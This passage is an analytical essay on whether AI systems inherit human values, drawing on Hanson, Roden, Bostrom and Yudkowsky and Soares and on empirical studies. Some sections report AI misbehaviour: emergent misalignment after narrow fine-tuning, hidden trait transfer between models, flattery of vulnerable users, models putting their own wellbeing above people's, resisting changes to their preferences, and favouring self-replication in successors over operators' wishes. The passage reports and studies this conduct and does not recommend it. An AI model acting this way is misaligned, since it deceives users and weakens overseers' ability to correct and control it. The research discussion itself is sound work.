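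This later view supports the conclusion of the 2023 argument but undercuts its tracking premise. Values that nothing steers can drift far even in a stagnant economy, and they need not preserve love or law just because they are useful. The later view also makes the loss harder to dismiss. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic asked why anyone needs a theory of cultural evolution to say that low fertility will let illiberal cultures overtake liberal ones, and that this would be bad. Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that will disappear if very different cultures replace it. When Yudkowsky asked him about lost value in 2008, Hanson had said he was only describing the universe as it is, but in this reply he counted the replacement of one human culture by another as a real loss.

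## Whether AI systems are descendants that inherit human values

Hanson's forecast of cultural change is about human descendants. He treats AI successors the same way because he thinks AIs are also our descendants and will resemble us. A definition can settle whether AIs count as descendants, but whether they inherit our values is an empirical question that depends on what people pass on to them.

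### What makes something a descendant

Hanson's Darwinian notion of a descendant requires heritable resemblance but not shared DNA, and it rests on a broad idea of a gene. In his Quillette essay, he used "genes" for whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. By this definition, a wedding custom is a gene. He held that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been cultural. We give AIs such genes because we want them to share our world. Hanson's examples include laughter, friendship, markets and liberty, and he expects AIs to pass such genes on when they help build better AIs.

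Hanson treats descent as a matter of degree. On Overcoming Bias, he counted a computer virus as a descendant of the person who wrote it, but a poor one, because its line will soon die out. A virus that can change its own copies is a better descendant because its line might last. He also counts novels and the novels they inspire. He ranks advanced AIs high because they already inherit nearly everything in our culture that they can inherit.

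The label matters to Hanson because he thinks evolved creatures are robustly wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even strange ones. If AIs are descendants, wariness is the wrong habit to apply. Overcoming Bias' *Fertile Factions* supports this with an argument about taking sides. Hanson calls a faction fertile if its members carry more of your genes or memes than other people do. A meme is a unit of culture that spreads by copying, such as a tune, a technique or a belief. Selection can favour a habit of supporting a fertile faction, but not a general habit of supporting your own generation against later ones, because later generations carry your genes and memes too. Nor can it favour supporting introverts if each introvert does worse as their number grows, because the old proportions will then return.

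Hanson's main examples concern expansion into new territory. In one, the people of Earth forbid anyone to leave, fearing that settlers in space will one day outnumber and dominate them. Since no one lives in space yet, any settlers would descend from people on Earth, so the ban makes evolutionary sense only for those who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. Hanson applies the same reasoning to children built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules of life, who would be immune to ordinary diseases but would need special food. He then argues that people should oppose artificial minds on these grounds only if they expect to be worse than others at passing their memes to machines.

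The analogy is weakest on the point that matters most, whether the successors would inherit human values. Settlers would live somewhere else, and mirror children would have reversed chemistry, but both would have human minds and human parents, so there is little doubt that they would start out with human wants. An AI would have a different kind of mind. A reader of the post objected that artificial minds might share none of our memes or mental features, in which case supporting them would end ours.

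In the exchange that followed on Overcoming Bias, which is more instructive than the post, one commenter replied that copying does not depend on the material, since a meme can pass from a page of the Bible to a scribe's brain and back to a page. The objector accepted this but doubted that a superintelligence would bother to copy our memes, and suggested that it might discard most of them or keep a few copies in a library it rarely consulted. The other commenter expected the wheel, the screw, the pump and the lever to survive, and funny pictures of cats to disappear.

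Every feature on the list of survivors is a tool, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need tools as much as we do. An AI could therefore inherit much of human culture, and share enough features with us to count as a close descendant, without inheriting any of our final values. To measure value divergence, Hanson's test would have to consider which features are passed on as well as how many.

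### Roden's wide descent

The philosopher David Roden reached a broad notion of descent by another route, asking what it would mean for something to come after humanity. He raised the question in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) and developed his answer in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). He distinguished humans as a biological species from what he called the Wide Human, the system of interdependent people, languages, cities, markets and machines. Anything, even a toothbrush, is a wide human if it needs this system to function and contributes to its workings.

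He defined descent from this system in two clauses. A thing is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process that

- some part of the Wide Human caused, whether that part was biological, technological or both, or
- an existing wide human descendant caused.

In Roden's account, the descendants of a wide descendant are also wide descendants. AIs, synthetic organisms and minds copied from people into computers can all be wide descendants. Under what Roden calls the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical change enables it to function and replicate outside the human system, and anything descended from it is also posthuman. He thought that the AIs of his time did not meet this condition, because people had to build, maintain and power them.

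Unlike Hanson's definition, Roden's requires no resemblance. A paperclipper that escaped human control would be a full wide descendant by Roden's definition but a very poor descendant by Hanson's. Roden accepted this consequence, writing that the fact that a descendant has left the human system "implies nothing about its intrinsic properties". He compared the break to the formation of a new species, which depends on how populations relate to one another and not on any essence that one has and the other lacks.

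Roden also thought that we could not work out in advance what posthumans would value, because their character would emerge from a process that has to happen first. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that we cannot set any prior limit on how strange their experience might be. The reviewer added that posthumans might be agents without being moral agents, and thought Roden had given this possibility too little attention.

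Roden therefore supports Hanson's use of the word "descendant" but not his position on values. Roden's account also gives no reason to trust altered humans more than machines merely because of their origin, since both are wide descendants and either might turn out to want anything.

### Descendants on which lineage?

On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) criticizes Hanson's definition of descendants on biological grounds. It argues that Hanson conflates all forms of inheritance. Humans carry many independent lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, so a claim about descendants has to specify the line. Machines will probably inherit our memes, but they will not inherit our DNA unless people make a considerable effort to preserve it. People who object to being replaced are therefore not making an evolutionary mistake, because they are defending one lineage against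 competition from another. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria we excrete as descendants, though people have no instinct to indulge them.

Hanson could reply that he never claimed AIs would carry our DNA, and that culture has long influenced human behaviour more than genes have. But culture can have this influence without benefiting the people who carry it. The same author explains falling birth rates as the result of a contest between genes and memes that memes are winning. In small groups people learned mostly from relatives, so a meme did well when the family did well. Now people learn mostly from strangers, and a meme can spread even if it leaves the people who hold it childless. If this is right, the parts of our culture that copy most readily into machines may be bad for us. The blog gives no data for this explanation, which is one of many for the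 fall in births.

What machines could inherit also depends on whether human values come from genes or memes. If people get most of their final values from culture, a machine that learns from writing could pick up many of them. If those values depend on things that DNA builds, such as hunger, pain and attachment to one's children, a machine might learn only descriptions of them.

### How values could pass from people to machines

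The most capable AI systems today are built around language models, which learn to continue text. Human influence reaches them in four steps:

1. **Learning from human text.** The model adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it can predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human writing. To predict what a widow or a swindler will write next, it has to pick up patterns in what such people want.
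2. **Training by human feedback.** Developers train the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Often a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these preferences and does the scoring.
3. **Selection by customers.** Companies update released models using fresh data on which answers users prefer, and people keep paying for the products they like.
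4. **AIs training later AIs.** Models write training data, rank the answers of newer models, test half-finished versions and help to steer training runs.

Pretraining passes on the whole range of human wants, including cruel ones, because a model that predicts human writing well has to be able to continue a hateful letter as well as a kind one. Preference training is supposed to select from that range, but it relies on a reward model that pretraining has already shaped. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from two starting points, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2, with identical settings and the same human preferences. It used two separate sets, of about 77,000 and 850,000 preferences, to check that the result did not depend on one dataset. The reward models kept value biases of whichever model they had started from. Two developers could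 therefore consult the same people and still end up with AIs that have different value biases.

Customers favour whichever models please them at the time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, noted that users may systematically favour flattery, optimism or emotional warmth, and that their tastes may drift towards what the models already do. If so, people and models would shape each other, and a good match between them would be weak evidence that the models had inherited values people already held.

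Hanson's claim depends most on the fourth step. While people write the text, judge the answers and choose the products, they may correct a model that strays from human values. Once models do most of this work, there is no obvious way to restore any values they failed to inherit.

### Raising a child and training a model

These steps can be compared to bringing up a child. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposed filling the training text with the values developers want, so that a model absorbs them from the start. It argued that nobody would need to write down a complete code of values, since children can grow into decent people without anyone spelling out the rules.

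The usual objection is that upbringing works because of traits children already have. The structure and growth of the human brain limit how a child interprets what it is taught. Infants become attached to the people who care for them and are upset by their disapproval. A language model has neither these structures nor a childhood, so the same lessons may produce a different result. People who raise this objection often grant that upbringing might work for a machine that copied the brain closely and grew up in a body.

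The objection that AI systems lack human brains is a good one against anyone who argues only from the comparison with children. It is weaker against the claim that models can learn human values from text, because human brains produced the text. A writer's fear of shame or love of a daughter leaves traces in the text, and a model that predicts the text well has to represent those traces somehow. So the lack of a human brain does not prove that a model lacks human values. But we trust a stranger's child because nearly all children with ordinary brains and ordinary care turn out roughly like the rest of us, and that reason does not apply to a model.

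A further worry is that a model may imitate values without having them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested one form of imitation with invented currencies. The experimenters showed language models choices that people had supposedly made, such as taking 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas", perhaps only because 28 is more than 26. When the models then decided whether to take a safe option, they took it more often if it came in the currency people had chosen, although nothing implied that people liked that currency better. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, and it shrank as the models had to give up more to copy people. In its written answers to every query, GPT-4o inferred that people liked the currency.

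The models copied a pattern in human choices and misread the reason for it. A successor that did this with our moral choices could behave well when the pattern and the reason lead to the same action, and badly when they don't. But people also copy habits they don't understand. The experiment was also about money, so it gives little evidence about whether a model's apparent kindness is copied in the same way.

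An imitation of kindness that never failed would be as good as real kindness to the people who received it. The difference matters in situations unlike training, where a value the agent really holds should still guide its actions. Experiments on current models can therefore test whether models have stable preferences, whether those preferences guide their actions, and whether the preferences survive further training.

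### What current models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because a model might favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and counted how often each outcome won. They then fitted a standard model of noisy choice, in which every outcome x has an average worth μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance of preferring x to y is

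P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in worth into a probability. If one list of worths predicts choices that the researchers held back from the fitting, the choices are coherent.

Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Larger models' rankings were also more alike, which the researchers tentatively attributed to overlapping training text. If that is right, the models resemble one another partly because they share a source in human writing.

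Some of the preferences were ugly. By the researchers' estimate, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They modeled the worth of N units of a good as a·ln N + b, fitting a and b separately for each good, and looked for quantities of equal worth.

The logarithm makes such figures easy to misread. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. When a model's preferences depend little on quantity, a is small, so even a slight leaning towards one country produces an extreme exchange rate. GPT-4o may not hold American lives in contempt, but may care far less about the number of people than a decent person would. Either fault would matter in an AI with power over people's lives.

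Other results look more familiar. Like people, the larger models discounted future money hyperbolically, meaning steeply at first and then more gently. They were also generally averse to outcomes that gave them coercive power, and less willing than smaller models to see their own preferences change. The researchers noted that this last result does not show that present models resist changes to their values. But if such a tendency carried over into action, it would help preserve whatever values a lineage had, including any acquired by accident.

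Whether stated preferences guide action is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues also posed open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that the largest models named their own top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a later replication on seven newer models, again found coherent choices. Its fitted rankings predicted held-back choices across religions, animals, countries and policies with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. It then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and reported that the preferences did not work as incentives. We would doubt that a person loved animals if they would make no effort for their sake. This result similarly weakens both the hope that a language model holds good values and the fear of its bad ones.

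Neither study measured how far models' values are from those of people in general. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to do this for 106 models, using about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and 150,000 queries to each model across 625 scenarios. It scored people and models on ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, security, tradition and benevolence. On the resulting scale, people are 0.527 apart on average. The table gives distances from the average human profile.

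| Profile | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Largest group of people (37.1% of respondents) | 0.171 |
| Rarest group of people (10.5%) | 0.691 |
| Hunyuan 7B, the nearest model listed | 0.410 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Average of 10 open models | 0.752 |
| Average of 12 closed commercial models | 0.984 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the farthest | 1.505 |

Most of the leading models were closest to the rarest human group, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. On a related measure, the largest gap between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from even their nearest country. Many models' answers also varied less than those of people within any one country.

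The paper is inconsistent about whether the models sit at the edge of the human range or outside it. If some people share the models' unusual profile, it is a human profile, however rare, but if no respondent came near it, the models would already have left the part of goal space that people have explored. Comparing the models with countries does not settle this, because a country's profile is an average over many kinds of people, and an individual could match a model that no country resembles.

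Distance from the average person is also a poor guide to how bad a successor's favoured future would be. A saint's values are far from the average person's, yet we might prefer to have the saint in charge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that training pushed the models towards preferences that people approve of in principle, which would explain some of the gap. They also found that benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all) barely changed when prompts put a model under social or economic pressure, whereas power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily.

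Another limitation of the survey is that it scores every answer along ten dimensions that psychologists devised to describe people. A model with a craving that no human has ever had would still receive ten ordinary-looking scores, none of which would reflect the craving. This kind of evidence can show that models lean towards recognisably human concerns, but it cannot show that they have no others.

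### How little it takes to shift a model

Training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took a safety-trained model and trained it further on insecure computer code. It then gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". They called this effect emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on several open models with other narrow material, including risky financial advice, and tested the resulting models on up to 1,414 ordinary user questions. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow material, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

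One of their comparisons used only human writing. They collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained one version of a model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. Both versions became broadly misaligned, though the one trained on downvoted answers was worse. This suggests that further training of any kind can wear away earlier safety training, and that bad training data is only part of the cause.

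A common explanation is that the model contains many characters learned from human text, and that narrow training brings out an unpleasant one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues thought this might describe a correlation better than a mechanism. They found some evidence that the human text has an influence. Across questions, a model's harmlessness was mildly correlated (about 0.3 on average in the two larger tests) with that of the raw model before any safety training.

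If the persona explanation is right, it supports both sides of the dispute over whether AI systems are our descendants. The villainous persona has the resentments and greed of people in books and on forums, so even a misaligned model stays fairly close to us. But the model's good conduct also comes from one persona among many, and a modest amount of training on an unrelated subject can replace that persona, whereas most people do not become cruel to strangers after a few weeks of writing careless code.

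### What later models keep

If AIs train later AIs, values could also pass between them through data in which nobody can see those values. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the lists contained nothing about animals.

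Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a model further by keeping its original weights fixed and adjusting only a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. Preferences transferred most strongly at middling ranks, weakly at very low or high ones, and not at all when the whole model was trained. Transfer also depended on the student's instructions. One student, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 12.9 per cent when the test had none. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9 per cent.

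So this route looks like an unreliable way to pass on values, good or bad. It may be more reliable in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently, though they used a commercial service whose training methods OpenAI does not disclose. The trait passed on in these experiments, a liking for an animal, is also much simpler than a concern for justice.

Longer chains of models come closer to Hanson's picture of AIs passing their own features on to later AIs. Roe and colleagues gave small and medium-sized models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new generation on the output of the one before. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the starting model's.

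When each generation began again from the same original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 trials that used written documents showed amplification, though with enough data a trait could last for at least 20 rounds. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when the models learned from preferences that always marked the latest model's answers as better, and when each generation continued from the weights of the last.

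Roe and colleagues found the fading of traits reassuring because they were worried about harmful ones. But a lineage that loses its contempt for humanity by this process could lose its concern for humanity too. Human upbringing resembles the condition in which each model started afresh and traits did not run away, because each baby starts from roughly the same genes as the babies of the last generation, whatever its parents have become. An AI lineage could have a similarly stable starting point if every model began by learning from human text, but that starting point would become less stable as more of the available text came from earlier models.

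Simple arithmetic shows why the anchor matters. Suppose that each generation adds an error of size d to the values it receives. If nothing corrects the errors and they all point the same way, the total after n generations is n × d. If each generation also removes a fraction c of the error so far, the total can never exceed d/c. With d at 0.01 and c at 0.1, the error settles near 0.1, whether the lineage runs for a hundred generations or four thousand. Without correction it reaches 1 after a hundred generations. (The figures are invented, and real errors might partly cancel.)

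Some models seem to keep a stable core of values when they revise themselves. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before any conversation. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six. In one run that Stroganov extended by hand, GPT-4o revised its prompt a hundred times and still stated these values. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, whereas GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent. The models' weights never changed, though, so the same underlying model made the revisions in each round. Stroganov also measured only what the prompts stated, so the models' behaviour could have changed even where the stated values persisted.

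Inheritance becomes more complicated when models help design their successors. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that some models, when they conceive of themselves as plural, accept other copies as themselves and prefer to replicate themselves. Because a successor shares its maker's lineage and may inherit its goals, such a model could have a reason to reproduce itself in the successor and neglect what its operators asked for. The study therefore gives models control over a successor's configuration and tests whether they train it as their own continuation, as their subordinate or as a servant of the operator. A model that chose continuation would be behaving as Hanson expects a descendant to, and would pass on human values only to the extent that it had them.

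In Stroganov's runs and in those of Roe and colleagues, the models did not become more capable from one round to the next. Present behaviour therefore suggests that an AI lineage starts with goals fairly close to ours, compared with the range of possible goals. It is much weaker evidence about the goals of later generations, once each is more capable than the last and people no longer check what it is taught.

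## The argument that AI goals come from a much wider space

Someone can accept that today's language models have picked up recognisably human concerns and still fear AI successors far more than posthuman descendants. The fear is about everything else that AI development could produce. In steps, the argument is:

1. The space of possible goals is vast.
2. The minds that human evolution and culture produce fill a tiny part of it.
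3. The process that makes AIs can reach outside that part.
4. So AI goals will probably lie far outside anything that a human lineage would hold.

Steps 1 to 3 are about what could exist and where AI development could go. Step 4 adds the word "probably", but none of the earlier steps is about probability. The number of possible minds, however large, can't establish how likely any of them is.

### A dot on a map

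Yudkowsky gave the standard picture in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He pictured a sphere of possible minds in which all living humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in basic design. An ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which might be far smarter than we are but would still be recognisably people. A larger volume holds posthuman minds, which he defined as everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere holds all other possible minds, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman.

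Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that "What will AIs do?" was a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, as humans do. He compared the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, since the things it covers need not resemble one another. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share some molecular machinery that has hardly changed in two billion years.

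Posthuman descendants are well away from the dot on this map but still inside a boundary. That boundary comes from a definition, so the map does not show that human lineages have limits. If a lineage that kept redesigning its own brains could become anything, the posthuman volume would fill the whole sphere.

To show how large the space of possible minds is, Yudkowsky considered only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of those, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has a certain property has that many chances to be true. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated every mind as software and concluded that there are infinitely many.

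These figures count possible minds, but the argument is about the number of possible goals, and two minds can differ in billions of bits of memory and still want the same thing. The space of goals is also vast, though. For any string of 1,000 binary digits, an agent could have the goal of making as many copies of it as possible. There are 2^1000 such strings, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a future devoted to copying any one of them would be worthless to us.

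*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates how little of the space of possible minds humans occupy by comparing the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different because we judge personality on a scale set by human variation, but someone who saw their brains side by side might not know whose was whose. Bostrom expected even an intelligent alien to resemble us in some ways. Evolution would probably have given it motives related to food, temperature, injury and offspring, and if it lived in groups it might resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

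### Whether intelligence narrows the goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is useful whatever the goal. On this view, a mind intelligent enough to run the world need not conclude that counting sand is pointless. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

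The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he described ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would produce such motivation.

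Bostrom also considered a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still plan very well around his preference, and the thesis is only about that kind of ability.

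*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large part of Bostrom's graph of possible combinations of intelligence and goals is empty. His answer was that an agent might plan impeccably but lack a faculty needed to fully grasp morality. The objection would succeed if nobody could plan well without that faculty, but human experience suggests otherwise. Many swindlers plan very well and know what other people call wrong. If we say that they don't truly grasp why it is wrong, we admit that people can plan well without fully grasping morality.

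Scott Aaronson doubted the thesis for a different reason. In Lantz's account, he found it hard to imagine something clever enough to take over the world and yet uninteresting, though he wondered whether this was a failure of his own imagination. He now tells academic colleagues who dismiss the scenario as science fiction that no deep principle rules it out, and those who expect it that none makes it inevitable.

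Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be practically easy. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. It also argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. If this is right, AI development can produce goals outside the human range, but it could still do so very rarely.

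Bostrom made one claim that bears on likelihood, that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer writes the goal by hand, since a few lines of code can define a count and nobody knows how many it would take to define kindness. But developers of language models start by training them on human writing, and with that method it is not obvious which kind of AI would be harder to build.

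### From possible to probable

Hanson accepts that AI could in principle have any values, but according to Lantz, he told Aaronson that near-term AIs will almost certainly be a lot like us and will become very different only later. He thought it unfair to compare the strangest AIs of the distant future with people today. He called the paperclipper a cartoonish extreme because he could not imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour it.

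This concession commits him to a difference in reach, at least between AIs and humans as they are now. He can still defend a claim about probability, but only for a limited period, since he expects AIs to move away from us eventually. His 2023 post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, asked whether it could matter so much that descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. The wider-space argument gives a reason it could, if the different materials and methods spread probability over a different region of possible goals.

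Hanson had described people who imagine values wandering at random through a many-dimensional space until they reach places that nobody today would value. Aaronson replied that he did not know what the measure over possible values was supposed to be. A measure assigns a weight to each region of a space, and without one the phrase "a random goal" has no meaning. He said that what matters in practice is the distribution of values in the AIs we are likely to create.

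A worked example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that there are 2^1000 possible goals and that 2^900 of them are human-like. The human-like region is enormous, with more than 10^270 goals in it. In a uniform draw, where every goal is equally likely, the chance of finding one is

2^900 / 2^1000 = 2^-100,

or about 8 in 10^31. Now suppose that a training process puts 90 per cent of its weight on the human-like region. It finds a human-like goal nine times in ten, although the space is exactly as large as before. The table gives some cases in between. The left column shows how many times more weight the process gives to each human-like goal than to each of the others.

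| Extra weight on each human-like goal | Chance that the AI's goal is human-like |
|---|---|
| None (uniform draw) | 8 in 10^31 |
| 1,000 times | 8 in 10^28 |
| 10^15 times | 8 in 10^16 |
| 1.1 × 10^31 times | 9 in 10 |

A factor of 10^31 is only about 103 doublings. If all the human-like goals pass each of a series of yes-or-no tests, and half of the remaining others fail each one, about a hundred tests would be enough. AI training uses billions of examples, so a vast goal space is not much of an obstacle if training can tell the goals apart.

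The uniform draw is also hard to define. If there are infinitely many goals, as there are infinitely many minds in Yampolskiy's treatment, a uniform draw is impossible. The probabilities would add up to more than 1 if every goal had the same positive probability, and to zero if every goal had probability zero. Even in a finite space, the result depends on how we group the goals. If we list the string-copying goals one by one, they far outnumber all the others, but if we count them as a single kind of goal with the string left blank, they add only one entry. The goals themselves give us no basis for choosing between these lists.

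None of this shows that AIs will have human-like goals. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Even if it were correct, a one in ten chance of something else would be a large risk when everyone's future depends on the result. The example also leaves open a question that a reader, stcredzero, raised in the comments on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay. The range of possible AIs is practically boundless, but stcredzero asked about the much smaller set that a civilisation like ours could discover or invent in the near term.

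The main lesson of Yudkowsky's essay is a similar warning against generalising over the whole space of possible minds, whether by claiming that all minds do something or that none do. He wanted people to discuss what a particular mind does as a result of how it is made. His warning applies both to the claim that no AI would share our values and to the claim that every sufficiently clever AI would be kind.

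### What natural selection built

In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect an AI's preferences to be related to human ones in a "tangential, strange, and complicated way". They do not claim that AI goals are random, so the book needs to explain how training produces preferences, and its main model is natural selection.

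Another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, begins with the example of squirrels hiding nuts. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. A squirrel that stored nuts because it wanted to pass on its genes would also have survived, but it would have needed a brain that understood winter, hunger, mating and the links between them. The urge evolved first because it was easier to build. The squirrel wants a proxy, something that correlated with reproductive success in the conditions where the urge evolved.

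Human tastes developed in the same way. Sweet foods tended to be nutritious, and nutrition helped our ancestors reproduce, so selection gave us a taste for sugar and no direct concern for nutrition or reproduction. The proxy worked until people could make food sweeter than anything their ancestors ate. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a technological upgrade turned a small gap between what people pursued and what had helped them into a big one. He expects the same to happen with AIs and thinks their present helpfulness probably won't last.

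Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training AI models, adjusts a model's weights a little at a time in whichever direction improves its score. Like selection, it rewards behaviour that works, regardless of why the model does it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it tends to favour whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour at the time. Their main example from current systems is flattery. Developers wanted helpful models, but users rewarded flattery, and the models appear to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which they act on even with users on the edge of psychosis.

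How well the comparison holds depends on why natural selection did not produce minds that aim at genetic fitness. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives two reasons. First, no early brain could represent the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, let alone want it. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies in its relatives, and biologists worked out the full idea only in the last century or so. Second, evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch once better planning became possible, so it attached planning to the old rewards. The result was "a thousand shards of desire" instead of a single desire for fitness.

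The first of these reasons is much weaker for language models. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed the book's argument, made this point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He observed that natural selection could not aim human motives at fitness because humans had no concept of it, whereas an AI that learns from human text has concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before developers start to shape what it does. He granted that knowing what a concept means is not the same as caring about it, but thought that learning a concept early makes it more likely to structure the AI's motives.

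Others would replace the comparison with evolution altogether. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares training to breeding, in which someone chooses which animals reproduce with a result in mind. The post agrees that a model can have a concept of human welfare without being motivated by it, but holds that good later training can largely connect the concept to the model's motivation. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* instead compares training to the learning people do within their lives, which is far faster than genetic change. At two updates a second, which it treats as a conservative figure, a brain would update about 1.6 billion times in a 25-year generation, while genetic selection acts once. If AI training resembles growing up more than it resembles evolution, we can learn less about it from the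 record of evolution.

Even if we accept the comparison, it is less alarming than it first appears. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why AIs should develop bizarre preferences when nearly all organisms have very normal ones. Human tastes extended beyond the foods they evolved on, but not in arbitrary directions. People like ice cream, which their ancestors never tasted, but they do not drink jet fuel, although it contains plenty of energy.

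A defender of the book can answer that these preferences look normal to us because we share them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also among the supplements, argues that other minds need not have even a drive as useful as curiosity. People investigate odd things because they enjoy it, and what they learn is often useful. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a mind that would get the same benefit without the pleasure, by working out when an investigation was likely to be worthwhile.

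### Many goals, one behaviour

The main difficulty with relying on training to pick out human-like goals is that training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of one model that wants to do what is genuinely helpful and another that wants to make people say it is helpful. The training data fits both. A third model might want something humans have no name for and be helpful as a means of getting it.

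Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the problem precise. Let H be the claim that the model's goal is human-like, and B the good behaviour seen in training. Then

odds of H after seeing B = odds of H before × P(B given H) / P(B given not-H).

A billion examples would not change the odds that a model has human-like goals if models with other goals would do just as well on them. A hundred tests that distinguish between the goals could outweigh even an enormous goal space. Defenders of the argument add that nothing favours human-like goals among those that pass. On that assumption the size of the space matters again, because nearly all the remaining goals would be alien.

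But saying "nothing favours" means treating the surviving goals as equally likely. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because they think training settles on whatever is easiest to build. The useful question is therefore which motives are easiest to build in a system that has already learned from a huge body of human writing.

*If AIs are trained on human data...*, a supplement on whether such training gives an AI more human concerns, answers "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It draws a comparison with monkeys at typewriters trying to produce the works of Shakespeare. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors makes success astronomically more likely, but still astronomically unlikely. The supplement argues that human text might give an AI short words for human concepts, and some of those might get mixed up with its drives, but jumbling the words together would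 not produce a good set of drives.

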